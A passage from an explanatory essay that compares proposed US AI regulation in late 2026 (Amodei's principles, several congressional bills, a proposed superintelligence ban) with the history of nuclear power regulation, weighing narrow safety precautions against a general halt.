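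If a lead in AI brings military power, a country that slows down on its own would lose more than countries lost by giving up reactors. This is a strong objection to a halt in one country, but a much weaker one to outside testing or to a pause that rivals would match. A slowdown in one country would also leave its people exposed to accidents elsewhere, as Western Europeans were exposed to fallout from Chernobyl.

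Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons are probably a better precedent for AI than the rules for power plants. They worked best where a country needed something that only a few suppliers made, such as reactor fuel. Advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers, but they are easier to hide than an enrichment plant. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Huang denied knowing of any diversion.

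The AI race is also affecting nuclear power. CNAS calls the shortage of nuclear power a bottleneck for AI, which needs a great deal of electricity. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is using competition in AI to justify weaker nuclear safety rules.

AI companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes them as hostages of one another, because a reckless company puts pressure on the others to follow and a disaster at one could discredit them all. Bhardwaj recommends that they police themselves as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island, when utilities set up a body through which they could inspect one another's plants and share news of faults.

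Cooperating on safety was easier for utilities, since most had a local monopoly and lost no customers by helping a utility in another state. AI companies sell to the same customers, and Sacks's talk of a cartel suggests they could face trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Sharing reports of faults would raise fewer objections. The nuclear inspections also worked alongside a regulator that could shut a plant, so they don't show that an industry can manage without a regulator.

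### Narrow precautions and a general halt

By early December 2026 American politicians had several proposals to consider. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, as well as the wait of 60 to 90 days. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and in September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

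| Proposal | Main restriction | Closest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Tests and a short wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Low-power tests before a full licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The industry's own inspections, with a regulator behind them |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | An operating licence |
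| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Resident inspectors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Austria's ban on nuclear power plants |

Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Nuclear history gives some support to that fear, because the AEC was too close to the companies it regulated. But the remedy was a more independent regulator, and the stricter rules did not protect the established companies. Reactor manufacturers lost most of their orders. Congress could guard against capture by keeping Anthropic and its rivals from choosing their own examiners, while still having them examined.

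The bills' main weakness may be that they would take effect too slowly. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. The three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so they would not create the single national rule that Ng wants.

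Another risk is that a vague duty will expand. In September, according to Ya Libnan, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. ALARA put a similar duty on nuclear plants, and the NRC now says plants came to treat every possible reduction in dose as compulsory. An AI duty could expand in the same way unless the law sets how much a company must spend to prevent a given amount of harm.

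Most of these measures resemble the nuclear precautions that look best in hindsight. Better emergency cooling and fire protection let the reactors keep running and would have been worth their cost even if accidents were fairly unlikely. Similarly, independent tests, secure test systems and evaluators inside companies would cost little compared with the benefits of AI, and they would produce the evidence missing from the debate over larger risks. Licensing could become expensive if reviews took years, as they did for reactors, so the length of each review matters more than whether Congress calls it a licence.

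A general halt needs much stronger evidence, because it would give up the benefits of every advanced system to avoid the dangers of some. *Reason* argued in November that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Conley quotes Sanders's reason for the bill, that "the future of humanity is at stake". If the chance of extinction is as high as some insiders believe, and a halt would lower it substantially, the benefits are worth giving up. The nuclear case can neither confirm nor refute that belief, because no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

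In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and that condition is still unmet 50 years later. A pause on AI that lasted until developers proved their systems safe could become permanent in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it. A pause with an end date, or with a test that a safe system could pass, would avoid this.

Congress is unlikely to settle any of this before January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", and Stanton thinks the White House may resist whatever Democrats pass. Some precautions are going ahead anyway. Constantin reports that in the autumn OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. The White House has given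 frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
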